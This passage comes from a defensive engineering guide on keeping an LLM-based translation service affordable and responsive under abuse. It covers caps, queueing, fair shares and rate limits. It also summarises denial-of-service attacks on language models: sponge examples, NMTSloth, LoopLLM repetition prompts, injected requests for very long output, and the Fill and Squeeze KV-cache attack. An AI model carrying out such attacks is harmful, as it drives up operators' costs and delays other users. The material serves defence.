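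The same sentence needs different numbers of tokens in different languages. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary built from character sequences frequent in its training data. A common English word is often a single token, while a word from a language with little training data may break into many short pieces. Zhang and his co-authors cite earlier research showing that some languages needed up to 13 times as many tokens as English with tokenizers built mainly around English. With multilingual tokenizers, several languages still needed 2.5 times as many.

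Response times and encrypted message lengths differ consistently between target languages. In their experiment, the researchers profiled three translation models with 1,000 requests per target language, then used only these two measurements to identify the target language of other translations, with an average precision between 76% and 83%. An eavesdropper could therefore learn which language a person reads, but an operator can also use these patterns to predict how long a translation should be.

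On the example service, a language that needs 2.5 times as many output tokens raises the cost of a job from $0.006 to $0.0135. With 13 times as many, the job costs $0.066 and takes 130 seconds. Those ratios date from 2024 or before, and newer tokenizers may encode more languages efficiently, so operators should measure the ratios for their own model. A few hundred existing translations per language would be enough for a first estimate.

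### Texts designed to slow a model down

Sponge examples are inputs chosen to make a model do as much work as possible. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov and five co-authors attacked Microsoft Azure's translator without knowing how it worked. Their program sent a pool of 500 texts, each 50 characters long, and timed the responses. It kept the tenth of the texts that took longest, joined the beginning of one to the end of another, changed some words at random and sent the new pool. After 50 rounds, the slowest response took up to 6 seconds, compared with a baseline of 1 millisecond. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long, yet Azure gave them confidence scores above 0.9.

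Later writers repeat the figure of a 6,000-fold slowdown, but it is that high largely because the baseline was tiny. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, warns that a large ratio may reflect a small starting value more than a large practical effect. On the example service, where a job normally takes 3 seconds, a 6-second job would only double the load. Still, the inputs were very short. Azure accepted up to 10,000 characters per request, and the researchers expected longer texts to do more damage.

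In tests on two open English–German translation models, sponge texts took about 25 times as long to translate as ordinary text of the same length. Random strings took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long, partly because the tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into more pieces. Sponge texts developed against a different model typically took only two to three times as long. An attacker needs many attempts against the actual target to get the full effect.

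The researchers paid for those attempts, which took about 200,000 queries to Azure. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) adds that the search slows as it succeeds, because the attacker has to wait for each delayed response. On a forum, the operator would pay for the queries, but the attacker could see only when a translation appeared, and that time includes the wait in the queue.

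Attempts to reproduce the 2020 results on image models have had mixed success. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that couldn't reproduce the original results on image classifiers and found an energy increase of at most about 3%. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also retested only image models. An image classifier does nearly the same amount of work for every picture, while a translator's work varies with the length of its output, so these results don't refute the Azure test. However, that test dates from 2020, and today's Azure may respond differently.

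A later attack on text models, NMTSloth, changes a single character or token so that a translation model doesn't stop where it should. According to Gu and colleagues, it increased processing time by 85% to 3,153% on three public translation systems. A related method lengthened LLM responses by similar amounts. Both normally need access to the model's internal values. A newer attack, LoopLLM, makes a model repeat itself until it has used more than 90% of its output limit, and prompts developed on open models also worked on some commercial ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have replaced those two, and a translation prompt might weaken the attack. But an attacker may not need these methods, because an injected request for a very long essay can have the same effect.

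When an attack reaches the output limit, which the operator chooses, the slowdown depends mainly on that limit divided by the normal output length. In the example, a text that should produce 1,000 tokens can produce 64 times as many under the model's own maximum, but only twice as many under a cap of 2,000.

### High usage without an attacker

Ordinary faults and settings can also raise costs. In a 2025 thread on Discourse's support forum, *The usage problem after using AI translation*, an administrator described setting the software to translate all of a forum's old posts. The usage graph showed many input and output tokens for two days, then input tokens but no output. The administrator asked how to reduce the cost.

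Staff called the graph concerning and supplied a database query that searched the previous day's records for posts of under 1,000 characters whose responses had used more than 10,000 tokens. They wrote that the number of response tokens should normally be close to the post's length in characters, and no more than 1.5 times that length. A 1,000-character post should therefore produce at most 1,500 tokens.

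According to the Hebrew version of the thread, *בעיית השימוש לאחר שימוש בתרגום AI*, the forum used GPT-4.1 Nano, supported English and Japanese, and had been processing 1,000 old posts an hour. Each post needed three calls, one to detect the language and two to translate, so the software made about 3,000 calls an hour. Staff recommended 50 posts an hour and said they should add an upper limit to the setting.

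The query returned nothing, and nobody established a cause. The empty result was predictable because the query looked for very long responses, while the administrator had described missing ones. Failed calls would produce such a graph, and so would language detection, which reads a whole post and writes only a short code. An attacker whose posts made every translation fail would also produce one. To tell these apart, an operator needs to log each call's purpose, post, author, attempt number, input and output token counts, and the reason the model stopped.

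In *AI translation backfill not working after all settings configured*, another administrator's forum reached its limit of 250 requests a day after only one post had been translated. The administrator found that each translation used about 1,400 tokens, far below the provider's limit of 250,000 a minute, and asked why one post took more than 250 requests. Repeated attempts could explain this. A cap on tokens per call would not have helped, since every call was small.

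### Setting the caps

The service can limit each quantity in the formula, as well as time. The settings below suit the example service and are a starting point for testing, not recommendations for every operator.

| Cap | Example setting | Side effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the request | 64,000 bytes | Scripts that use more bytes per character reach it sooner |
| Source text | 4,000 tokens, prompt included | Authors have to split long articles |
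| Output | Twice the normal length for the language pair, plus 100 tokens | An unusually long translation stops in mid-sentence |
| Time per attempt | 1.5 times what the longest permitted output needs | Translations fail when the provider is slow |
| Attempts | 3 in total | A brief outage can leave a text untranslated |
| Target languages | 12 for a new text, 1 for a reader's request | Readers of other languages have to wait or ask |

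If each translation has about as many tokens as the source, the longest permitted text produces at most 8,100 output tokens per attempt, and the whole job costs at most 12 × 3 × ($0.004 + $0.0405), or about $1.60.

**Request size.** The server should check a request's size before parsing it, because parsing a huge message already uses memory and processing time. For example, *fix(api): cap translation request bodies* (tngus6007, 2026) proposed a limit of 1 KiB (1,024 bytes) for a translation endpoint in the open-source project Capgo, which needed little more than a target language. The software would refuse anything larger before it touched the cache, the queue or the model. The code first checked the size declared in the request's header, then counted the bytes as they arrived, since a caller can omit the header or falsify it. A maintainer closed the proposal as AI-generated spam, and a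 reviewer had found that its tests failed, so it isn't evidence of a real flaw in Capgo, but the order of the checks is sound. An endpoint that accepts free text needs a higher limit, which should allow for the script, because Hindi letters take three bytes each in the standard UTF-8 encoding, compared with one for an unaccented English letter.

**Source text.** A character count is only a rough guide to how much computation a text needs, as the experiment with random strings shows. The service should instead run the model's own tokenizer on the text before queueing the job, which takes very little computation. A single token limit is unfair to languages that need more tokens for the same content, but the operator can raise the limit for those languages. If the service splits long texts itself, it should also cap the total length. Otherwise, a 40,000-token article becomes ten pieces and 120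 jobs.

The worker should pass the output cap to the provider as a setting of the call. An instruction such as "be brief" doesn't enforce a limit, because the model can exceed it and an injected instruction can contradict it. The cap can be based on the normal lengths the operator has already worked out for checking translations. A flat cap at twice the input would cut off every full translation into a language that needs 2.5 times the tokens. The extra 100 tokens are for short labels, where one added word can double the length.

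Most model APIs report whether an answer ended normally or reached the output limit. The worker should discard a translation that reached the limit, since half a safety warning can be worse than none, and it shouldn't resend the same text with the same limit. If the worker expects JSON, a truncated answer also looks like a formatting error, and software that automatically retries formatting errors will pay for the same failure on each retry.

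Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers generally charge for it as output. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made such models write 18,759 tokens on average. For translation, the operator can usually turn reasoning off or choose the lowest setting. Otherwise the cap has to leave room for reasoning, or the model may reach the cap before it starts translating. The attack evaded the detectors in its tests more than 98% of the time, which is a good reason to apply the cap to every text, not only suspicious ones.

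Each attempt also needs a deadline, because an output cap doesn't help if the provider is slow or the connection hangs. The worker should cancel the call when the deadline passes. If it only stops waiting, the model may keep generating text at the operator's expense while the worker starts a second attempt. The deadline has to scale with the output cap for the language. The example service needs 25 seconds to write a translation of 2,500 tokens, so a fixed limit of 20 seconds would make every translation of that length fail.

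Retries can multiply across layers. If the provider's software library tries each call three times and the worker tries each job three times, one translation can lead to nine calls, or 27 if the queue also delivers a failed job three times. The operator should turn off retries in all but one layer and keep the attempt count in the job record so that it survives a worker crash. Only temporary faults, such as a lost connection, justify another attempt.

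**Target languages.** The server should count languages after removing duplicates and alternative spellings of the same code. Before accepting a request, it should multiply that count by the number of linked items, so that the 156-job page isn't counted as 12 jobs. Reducing the list of languages saves money but leaves out smaller groups of readers. A fairer option is to translate new texts into the most-read languages immediately, and into each other language when a reader with an account first requests it. This reduces the initial number of jobs per text without removing any language from the site.

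## Keeping the queue moving under attack

A service that limits the resources each job can use can still receive more jobs than its workers can finish. The excess jobs wait in the queue, and a few formulas predict how long the delay will be and how long it will persist after the attack ends.

### The arithmetic of waiting

The arrival rate is the number of jobs that enter the queue each minute, and the service rate is the number that one worker finishes. Together they give the utilisation, the share of capacity in use:

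`utilisation = arrival rate ÷ (workers × service rate)`

The example service normally runs at 40 ÷ (4 × 20), or 50% of capacity. Above 100%, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. Sampathkumar (2025), in *The SRE’s Crystal Ball*, gives the example of four servers running at 225%. Doubling them to eight only lowers utilization to 112.5%, so the queue would still grow, and the service needs at least ten servers.

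Little's law connects the number of jobs with the time they take:

`jobs in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system`

When the example service has no backlog, each job spends about 3 seconds (0.05 minutes) in the system. At 40 jobs per minute, the system holds about 40 × 0.05 = 2 jobs on average, which keeps about two of the four workers busy.

Waits can be long even when utilization is below 100%, because jobs arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. A half-idle service soon catches up after a burst, but a nearly full one may still be working through it when the next burst comes. The table uses the standard formula for jobs that arrive at random and vary in length.

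| Jobs arriving per minute | Utilisation | Average wait for a worker |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 0.3 seconds |
| 64 | 80% | 2 seconds |
| 72 | 90% | 6 seconds |
| 76 | 95% | 13 seconds |
| 79 | 99% | 58 seconds |

The last three jobs a minute add 45 seconds to the average wait. Real waits would be longer, since each new text adds up to 12 jobs at once. Slower jobs have the same effect as more jobs. If the average job took 6 seconds instead of 3, the ordinary load alone would use all of the service's capacity.

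### Ten texts a minute

Suppose an attacker posts 10 new texts a minute, each for translation into 12 languages. They add 120 jobs to the ordinary 40, so 160 jobs arrive every minute and the workers finish 80. The backlog grows by 80 jobs a minute and reaches 800 after ten minutes, when the attack stops. Ordinary jobs keep arriving, so only the spare capacity reduces the backlog:

`time to clear = backlog ÷ (capacity − arrival rate) = 800 ÷ (80 − 40) = 20 minutes`

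Ten minutes of attack therefore cause half an hour of delay. A job that arrives just as the attack ends has 800 jobs ahead of it and waits ten minutes. InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* estimates this wait by dividing the queue length by the arrival rate, which here would give 800 ÷ 160, or five minutes. This estimate is too low because the wait depends on how fast the workers finish the jobs ahead.

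Over the whole half hour, 2,400 jobs arrive, or 80 a minute, and the backlog averages 400, so by Little's law the average wait is 400 ÷ 80 = 5 minutes. John Little explained in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011) that the law is exact over a limited period like this one, which starts and ends with nothing waiting.

Recovery time depends on spare capacity. With an ordinary load of 72 jobs a minute instead of 40, the same backlog would take 100 minutes to clear. In an InfoQ example, 25 workers have exactly enough capacity for the normal load, so the backlog of 3.6 million messages left by a fault never shrinks, even after all the workers are running properly again. Adding five workers would clear it in 30 minutes.

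A slow response also prolongs the delay. Amazon Builders' Library's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* allows about 30 minutes for an engineer to join, find the cause and stop it. On the example service, a 30-minute attack leaves a backlog of 2,400 jobs, which takes another hour to clear.

Callers who repeat their requests can keep the queue growing after the attacker has left. InfoQ describes an order-processing system whose payment service failed for about eight minutes. By the time the service recovered, repeated requests had raised the arrival rate to 2.5 times normal, and the queue grew for another 40 minutes. The same increase would raise the example's 40 ordinary jobs a minute to 100, more than its workers can finish.

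Adding workers shortens the queue but raises the bill. The operator needs eight workers to keep pace with the attack and nine or ten to keep waits tolerable. At $0.006 a job, the attacker's 120 jobs a minute cost the operator 72 cents a minute, or about $1,037 a day. A service that adds workers automatically should therefore cap their number and have a plan for what to do when it reaches the cap.

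### The queue inside the model server

Operators who run an open model on their own hardware have a second queue, inside the program that serves the model. This program works on many requests at once and stores intermediate results for every token so far in each request. These results are kept in the KV cache, in the graphics card's memory, so a request takes up more memory as its answer grows. When one request finishes, the next in the queue can start.

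If a server admits requests strictly in order and the next one needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits too, a problem called head-of-line blocking. Suppose 500 units are free, the first request needs 800, and the twenty behind it need 10 each. All twenty would fit in the free memory, but the server admits none of them.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, built an attack on this weakness. They first tested whether very long answers alone slow down other users. When LoopLLM attacks made up between half and three quarters of all requests to one model, other users' wait for a first token rose by less than 6%. A long request holds one place on the server while short ones pass through the others.

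The Fill and Squeeze attack first fills the server's memory with long answers, then keeps it full with small requests. This forces the server to repeatedly evict requests it has already started and then repeat or reload their work. The attacker estimates how full the memory is from how fast their own tokens arrive.

In the threat model, the attacker is an ordinary customer who has no access to the server's internals but needs the same model on the same type of graphics card to practise on. The tests targeted vLLM 0.11.2, a widely used serving program, with default settings. All customers share its memory without quotas, and it admits requests in order of arrival. The main tests ran three open models on a single graphics card.

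| Model | Normal wait for the first token | Attack with plain prompts | Attack with prompts that provoke long reasoning | Attacker's cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s | $0.75 and $0.42 |
| Gemma3-12B-it | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s | $0.67 and $0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s | $0.95 and $0.86 |

With plain prompts, tokens after the first also arrived 2.4 to 5.6 times more slowly. On Gemma, the wait for the first token grew more than 700-fold, to 98 seconds. A translation worker with a 30-second deadline would time out before the first token arrived, and its retry would go to the back of the same queue.

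Older attacks did more harm in these tests than the first experiment suggests. Long answers are harmless to other users only while the server has room to spare. The long-reasoning prompts, sent on a fixed schedule without the new method, delayed the DeepSeek model by 13 seconds. On SGLang, another serving program, LoopLLM delayed Gemma by 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze. SGLang reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so it can stop admitting requests while memory is still free.

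Wang and colleagues found two conditions that stopped the attack. Spreading the model over eight graphics cards gave it enough memory to withstand an attack of fixed strength. The attack also did not increase the wait for a first token on a version of Llama 3.1 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The researchers doubt that hard length limits can last, because customers want ever longer answers. That objection is weak for translation, because the operator can predict how long a translation should be.

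They also propose several changes to the server, but leave their measurement to later work:

- A memory quota for each customer, below the level that fills the server. It has to cover all of a customer's accounts, since an attacker can open several.
- Letting smaller requests pass one that doesn't fit. Long requests may then wait indefinitely, and an attacker can take the gaps with small requests of their own.
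- Evicting the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one, which may hurt honest users with long texts.
- Releasing output in batches, so that customers can't time individual tokens.

A background translation service already hides the timing of its output, because forum members see only the finished text. An attacker can still fill the memory without that timing, but the effect is smaller. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the average wait rose to 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 seconds for the full attack. The plain prompts also relied on answers about 12 times as long as the request. Capping output at twice the normal length of a translation would force the attacker to submit far more text for the same effect, though nobody has tested the attack against a translation service.

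### When the model is rented

When an operator rents a model, only the provider can set memory quotas or change the order in which it admits requests. The provider also sees the whole website as one customer, so even a model server that is perfectly fair to its customers can't protect one forum member from another. The operator has to do that in the website's own queue.

The provider's error codes help show where a delay comes from. Anthropic's API returns a 429 when an account has reached a limit and a 529 when the API is overloaded, which can happen when traffic is high across all users. After a 429, the operator should slow the workers and look for a caller who is using too much. After a 529, the workers can only wait or switch to another engine. A sudden rise in an organisation's usage can also produce a 429, as may happen when an operator starts twenty workers at once to clear a backlog,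 so the code doesn't always mean that a caller is using too much.

### Deciding what enters the queue

Mattermost, a team chat program, had a flaw that let any user who could upload files slow down uploads for everyone, because small documents could saturate a shared pool of workers, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-10600 Detail* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-10600* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 4.3 and lists the first fixed versions as 10.11.21, 11.6.6, 11.7.4 and 11.8.1.

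A translation queue can fail in several more ways, each with its own control. The settings are starting points for the example service.

| Control | Failure it prevents | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Merging identical pending jobs | A thousand readers of one untranslated page create a thousand jobs | One pending job per cache key |
| Maximum length | The queue grows until every translation comes too late | 400 jobs |
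| Separate queues | Bulk work holds up a reader who is waiting | One of the four workers serves readers first |
| Fair shares | One caller's flood delays everyone | The caller who has used least goes next |
| Expiry | Workers translate text that nobody needs any more | 2 minutes for a reader's request, 24 hours for a new post |
| Delayed retries with a limit | Failed jobs come straight back and add to the load | Second attempt after 1 minute, third after another 10 |
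| Dead-letter queue | A job that can never succeed occupies workers for ever | After the third failed attempt |
| Showing the original text | Readers get an error or an empty page | At once, with a label |

Merging requests requires a record of which translations are already queued or in progress. In the Capgo project, *Queue translation cache refreshes* (riderx, 2026) moved translation into a background queue and added a "pending" marker to the cache for each job. Such a marker should expire, or a crashed worker could block that translation permanently. The service should also check for the marker and set it in one step, so that two requests arriving together don't both find it missing.

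A merged job should list everyone who requested it, since one requester may lose access to the text while the others keep it. It should also take the priority of its most urgent requester. Otherwise, an attacker could request a popular page first and leave every later reader waiting in the attacker's backlog.

The operator has to set the queue's maximum length. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a website about software design, points out that neither Amazon's nor Google's queue service has a stated limit on the number of messages. The maximum is the longest acceptable wait multiplied by the processing rate. If jobs can wait five minutes and the service processes 80 a minute, the queue can hold 400 jobs.

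A single limit for the whole queue still lets the attacker crowd others out. If 120 of the attacker's jobs and 40 honest jobs arrive each minute and there is room for 80, the service would refuse about 60 of the attacker's jobs and 20 of the honest ones. Each caller therefore also needs its own, smaller limit.

Admission control means deciding whether to accept, delay or refuse a job before it enters the queue. A forum that refuses a translation job should still accept the post. It can publish the original immediately and run a regular sweep that queues untranslated posts when the workers have time. Bulk work should also enter the queue gradually. If the 12,000 jobs from a change of model all entered one queue at once, a reader's request behind them would wait two and a half hours.

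### First come, first served or fair shares

A queue that serves jobs in order of arrival gives the most capacity to whoever sends the most jobs. During the attack on the example service, the attacker sends three quarters of the arriving jobs, so three quarters of the jobs that the workers finish are the attacker's.

Fair sharing divides the capacity equally among active callers and gives whatever one caller doesn't use to the others. Suppose the ordinary 40 jobs a minute come from four authors with 10 jobs each. The attacker is a fifth caller, so each is entitled to 80 ÷ 5 = 16 jobs a minute. The authors need less than that, so all their jobs go through, and the attacker gets the remaining 40.

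| After ten minutes of attack | First come, first served | Fair shares, attacker has one account | Fair shares, attacker has ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest jobs finished per minute | 20 | 40 | 23 |
| Honest jobs waiting | 200 | Almost none | About 170 |
| Attacker's jobs waiting | 600 | 800 | About 630 |
| Wait for an author's newest job | 10 minutes | Seconds | About 7.5 minutes |
| Time to clear all jobs | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

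Fair sharing puts nearly all the delay on an attacker who uses a single account, though it doesn't reduce the total work or the bill. An attacker with ten accounts removes most of that benefit, because 14 callers then get fewer than six jobs a minute each. The operator can first divide the capacity between groups, such as half for established members and half for new accounts. Four established authors would then get all 40 of their jobs through, but honest newcomers would share the other half with the attacker.

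Serving clients in turn can share the server unequally because some requests take more work than others. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, compare a client who sends requests of 2,000 tokens with one who sends requests of 200. Taking turns gives the first client ten times as much service. Their Virtual Token Counter keeps a running total of the tokens processed for each client and serves the client with the lowest total next. It raises the total of a client who returns after a break, so that clients can't build up credit while idle and then take over the server.

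Unlike fixed per-client limits, the method also avoids holding a client back while the server is idle. There is a proven bound on how much the service to two clients with waiting jobs can differ. A translation service can keep the same totals in its own queue and count each output token as five input tokens, to match the example's prices. *Equinox* (2025) argues that equal token counts can still be unfair when one user sends many short requests and another sends a few long ones, so it keeps separate counters for the user's experience and the server's resources. Token counts are good enough for translation jobs of limited length, and operators already have them from their bills.

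Amazon's queue service, SQS, has offered ready-made fair queues since July 2025 (AWS, *Amazon SQS introduces fair queues for multi-tenant workloads*, 2025). According to AWS's *How Amazon SQS fair queues work*, a tenant counts as noisy if it has at least 30 jobs in progress and they make up more than 10% of the total, or if it takes more than 10% of recent processing time. SQS then hands out other tenants' jobs first, and delays the noisy tenant's jobs without dropping them.

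The example's four workers never have 30 jobs in progress, so only the second rule can apply. SQS also treats every job without a tenant label as a separate tenant. If a website labels only the jobs of logged-in users, SQS will treat a flood of anonymous requests as thousands of tenants with one job each and prioritize them over an author with many jobs.

Giving each customer its own queue is simpler, but the Amazon Builders' Library warns that this becomes unwieldy with tens or hundreds of customers. AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, instead assigns each customer to a few of a fixed number of queues and puts each job in the shortest of those. With eight queues and two per customer, there are 28 possible pairs. If an attacker fills one pair, only about one customer in 28 has no clear queue.

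### Old jobs and failing jobs

Fair shares set the order of jobs, but some waiting jobs are no longer worth doing because the reader has closed the page or the author has edited the post since it was queued. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* advises against backlogs that lead a service to process requests the client has already abandoned. To skip stale jobs, the worker can check a job's age and the text's current version before it calls the model. These checks take almost no compute. The regular sweep will pick up any post that still needs a translation.

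The Amazon Builders' Library suggests moving old jobs to a separate queue when they might still be useful. Workers finish the fresh jobs first and then return to the old ones.

Retries need a delay as well as a limit. Capgo's queue allows three retries, 60 seconds apart, so a job runs out of retries about three minutes after its first failure. If the provider's outage lasted slightly longer, every job that started early in it would fail permanently. Increasing the delay after each failure spreads the retries over a longer outage, and adding a random amount keeps hundreds of jobs from retrying in the same second. If the provider reports that it is overloaded, the service should pause all calls for a while and not count the failure toward any job's retry limit.

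Queue software can also create a duplicate attempt when nothing has failed. SQS gives a worker a set time to finish a job, then offers the job to another worker in case the first has crashed. If an attack slows the model beyond that time, several workers can end up translating the same text, and the extra calls slow the model further. The time limit should exceed the worker's own deadline for the call, or the worker should regularly report that it is still busy.

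A job that fails on its last attempt goes to the dead-letter queue, a separate store where engineers can examine it. The service should mark the job's cache key as failed for a few hours. Without the mark, the next visitor to the page would start the same three attempts again, and an attacker could trigger them at will. The operator should fix the cause before rerunning the stored jobs, and limit how many jobs from one caller rerun at once.

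Until a translation is ready, readers should see the original instead of waiting for the queue. Capgo redirects visitors to the English page if it has no translation, and shows an outdated translation if that is all it has. An outdated translation is usually better than none for a product description. But if a price, dosage or safety warning has changed, the service should show the current original.

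## Setting rate limits that hold

A rate limit caps how much one caller, or all callers together, may request in a period. This reduces the total work and the bill, which fair shares leave unchanged. Once a caller reaches the limit, the service refuses further requests, usually with error code 429 and the number of seconds to wait. Many limits are weaker than they look because the software miscounts, accepts the caller's claimed identity without checking it, or counts requests when the expense comes from the jobs they create.

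### Three ways to count

A fixed-window rate limiter set to 30 requests a minute counts the requests in each clock minute and resets to zero when the next minute begins. A caller can therefore send 30 requests at 12:00:59 and another 30 at 12:01:00, getting 60 through within two seconds. Shorter windows make it less useful to straddle the boundary this way. *Announcing API rate limits*, from the localisation company Lokalise, describes a limit that lets six requests through in one second and rejects the seventh. Under that limit, a caller who straddles the boundary gains only six extra requests.

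A sliding window counts the requests made in the 60 seconds before each new one. At 12:01:00, the 30 requests from a second earlier still count, so the service refuses more until 12:01:59. The software has to store each request's arrival time, which takes little space at these volumes. *Cloudflare Workers*, the documentation for one website's rate limiter, describes a version that allows each address 100 requests in any 60 seconds.

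A token bucket holds permits, which are unrelated to a language model's tokens. Each request uses one permit, and the software adds permits at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If a full bucket holds 10 permits and gains one every two seconds, a caller can send 10 requests at once and then one every two seconds. Up to 10 + 30 = 40 requests can therefore pass in a minute, so an operator who wants a maximum of 30 has to lower at least one of these two numbers.

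Cloudflare's *Build a rate limiter* includes working code for a token bucket that holds up to 10,000 permits and adds 1,000 a second. It also includes a shorter version that stores only the time when the next request is due. Each request moves that time forward, even if the code refuses the request because the time is already too far ahead. With a limit of one request every two seconds, a burst of 300 would push the time ten minutes ahead and lock out everyone who shares the caller's address for most of that period. Moving the time only for accepted requests avoids this.

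A token bucket suits users of a translation service, because an editor may publish three pages after a meeting and nothing else all day. Calls from the workers to the model provider need less room for bursts. *Request control*, the manual for the translation program Read Frog, recommends one request a second and a bucket capacity of one for a provider that allows 60 requests a minute and doesn't mention bursts.

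### Whose requests to count

Every way of identifying callers blocks some honest people and leaves attackers some way around it.

| The limit applies to each | How an attacker gets more | Whom it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Uses many addresses, or forges them | People who share an address |
| Account | Registers more accounts | Members who post a lot at once |
| Key | Creates or steals more keys | A customer with several programs on one key |
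| Tenant | Signs up as another customer | Colleagues of one heavy user |
| Whole service | Can't | Everyone, once the limit is reached |

Address limits are the least fair of these to readers. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or thousands of people can share one address in the older but still common IPv4 format, because of how mobile carriers and VPNs connect their customers. In slides on Cloudflare's traffic, Giotsas (2025) reports that these shared carrier addresses are three times as likely as others to be rate-limited, although their traffic looks no more bot-like. They make up the largest share of addresses in Africa, Central Asia and South-East Asia, where many readers need translations of English pages. If 300 people share an address that may send 30 requests a minute, each gets one request every ten minutes.

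Account limits are fairer, but their effectiveness depends on how hard it is to register. Bots created over 25,000 accounts on a mentoring site in just over an hour, according to mentor.sh's *Postmortem* (2025). If each account were allowed to order one text in 12 languages, the bots could create 300,000 jobs, which would cost $1,800 at the example price of $0.006 each.

A strict account limit also annoys ordinary readers. An older Discourse translation plugin limited everyone except staff to three translations a minute, until a user pointed out in *Make rate limit configurable* that this was too few for a multilingual forum. In *Why is there a cooldown on using the translate button?*, cyndiepooh made a similar complaint on a mobile game forum, and another member called the wait "sooo annoying". A reader of a busy thread can easily open more than three foreign-language posts in a minute,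 so the service should count only cache misses toward the limit.

Business translation services usually count requests per API key or per tenant. Stepes' *Rate Limits* lists a limit of 120 requests a minute per key. If customers can create keys freely, the limit also has to apply to each customer's total across all keys. Moderation API, a service for content reviewers, limits each organisation to 60 translations a minute, so one fast reviewer can make colleagues wait.

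A fixed rate limit per tenant is too low for large tenants or too high for small ones. The games platform Roblox gives each game 600 translation requests a minute plus 1.5 for every player online. A game with 100 players gets 750, and one with 10,000 gets 15,600. An attacker could raise a game's limit by adding fake players, but each one adds only 1.5 requests a minute.

Most services need several limits at once. For example, Discourse's *Available settings for global rate limits and throttling* lists two limits for each IP address: 200 requests a minute and 50 in ten seconds. Administrators can set these limits to warn without blocking, which helps them find out which legitimate visitors a new limit would affect.

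A rate limit fails if callers can choose the identifier it uses to count their requests. The Capgo project limited one endpoint by a device ID that callers sent with each request. Callers could change the ID to send unlimited requests and fill a database table, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-56324 Detail*.

### A limit that a burst could pass

Anyone who called Capgo's public translation endpoint could queue paid translation jobs. On 11 May 2026, *fix: rate limit translation queue requests* (Sauvikn98, 2026) proposed a limit of 30 requests a minute for each address. The endpoint would still return cached translations as before. On a cache miss, it would read the address's request count, add one, save the new count and refuse the request if the count was over 30.

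Several reviewers noticed that the software read the count in one step and wrote it in another, so requests that arrived together could all read the old count before any of them saved a new one. The table compares how this method and an atomic counter handle 100 simultaneous requests in the worst case. An atomic counter reads, checks and changes the count in one step that no other request can interrupt.

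| Stage | Separate read and write | Atomic counter |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the count | All 100 requests read 0 | The database handles one request at a time |
| Adding one | All 100 get 1 | The count rises 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| Comparing with the limit of 30 | All 100 pass | 30 pass, and the service refuses 70 |
| Count afterwards | 1 | 30 |

Since the whole burst raised the count by only one, the attacker could send 30 such bursts in the same minute and get 3,000 requests through. Real requests wouldn't overlap perfectly, but even a partial overlap defeats the limit. Merging identical jobs would have contained much of the damage at Capgo, where a request names only a target language, but it doesn't protect a service that accepts a new text with each request.

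CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, also found that when a minute ended, the software set a new end time but kept the old request count. A caller who made 20 requests in one minute and 15 in the next could have five refused, though neither minute came near the limit of 30. Normally the stored count expired after 60 seconds, which hid the fault. But if every request restarted those 60 seconds, a reader who asked for one translation every ten seconds would hit the limit after five minutes.

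Sauvikn98's test set the limit to one and sent two requests in sequence. The software accepted the first and refused the second, so the test passed despite both faults. The reviewers recommended a test that simultaneously sends more requests than the limit allows and counts how many jobs enter the queue. A test for the other fault would wait for the minute to end and check that the caller gets a full allowance again.

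The proposal also failed the project's automatic type checks. CodSpeed's *fix*, a performance report on the same proposal, shows that the original version from 11 May was still the latest 23 days later, with none of the corrections.

In a database such as PostgreSQL or SQLite, one statement can do the whole job:

```
INSERT INTO limits (caller, minute_start, used)
VALUES (:caller, :minute_start, 1)
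ON CONFLICT (caller, minute_start)
DO UPDATE SET used = limits.used + 1
WHERE limits.used < 30
RETURNING used;
```

The table needs a unique constraint on caller and minute. A caller's first request in a minute creates a row with a count of 1, and each later request adds 1. Once the count reaches 30, the statement neither updates the row nor returns one, and the service refuses the request. Each minute has its own row, so the count restarts correctly. This is still a fixed window, so a caller can send 30 requests just before a minute ends and 30 more just after.

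The choice of storage matters as much as the code. Capgo kept its counter in a Cloudflare cache, which Cloudflare doesn't copy between data centres, so each data centre would keep a separate count. This makes little difference for a single address, which usually reaches the same data centre, but an attacker could use one stolen key from five regions and get five allowances. Two reviewers suggested using either Cloudflare's KV store or a Durable Object, a small program with its own storage that can handle all the requests from one caller. In *create TTL cache in CF worker*, Chaika points out that KV is a poor choice for a limiter because a data centre can go on reading an old value for 60 seconds. Alchemy's *Rate limiting*, the manual for a tool that sets up cloud software, also recommends a Durable Object for exact counts.

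Operators also have to decide what happens when the limiter fails. Alchemy's sample code lets the request through, while Cloudflare's returns an error. A translation service can keep showing stored translations but refuse new jobs until the limiter recovers. Accepting new jobs in the meantime would allow unlimited spending during a fault that an attacker may have caused.

Finally, Capgo had two routes to its translation function. tngus6007's request-size limit, proposed the same day, eventually covered both, but Sauvikn98's change covered only one. LibreChat, a chat program, was released with the same mistake. Its developers limited how often users could copy a conversation with the "fork" command but forgot the "duplicate" command, which does the same resource-intensive work, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54037* (2026). As with permission checks, the limit belongs inside the function that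 creates the job.

### Callers who invent their address

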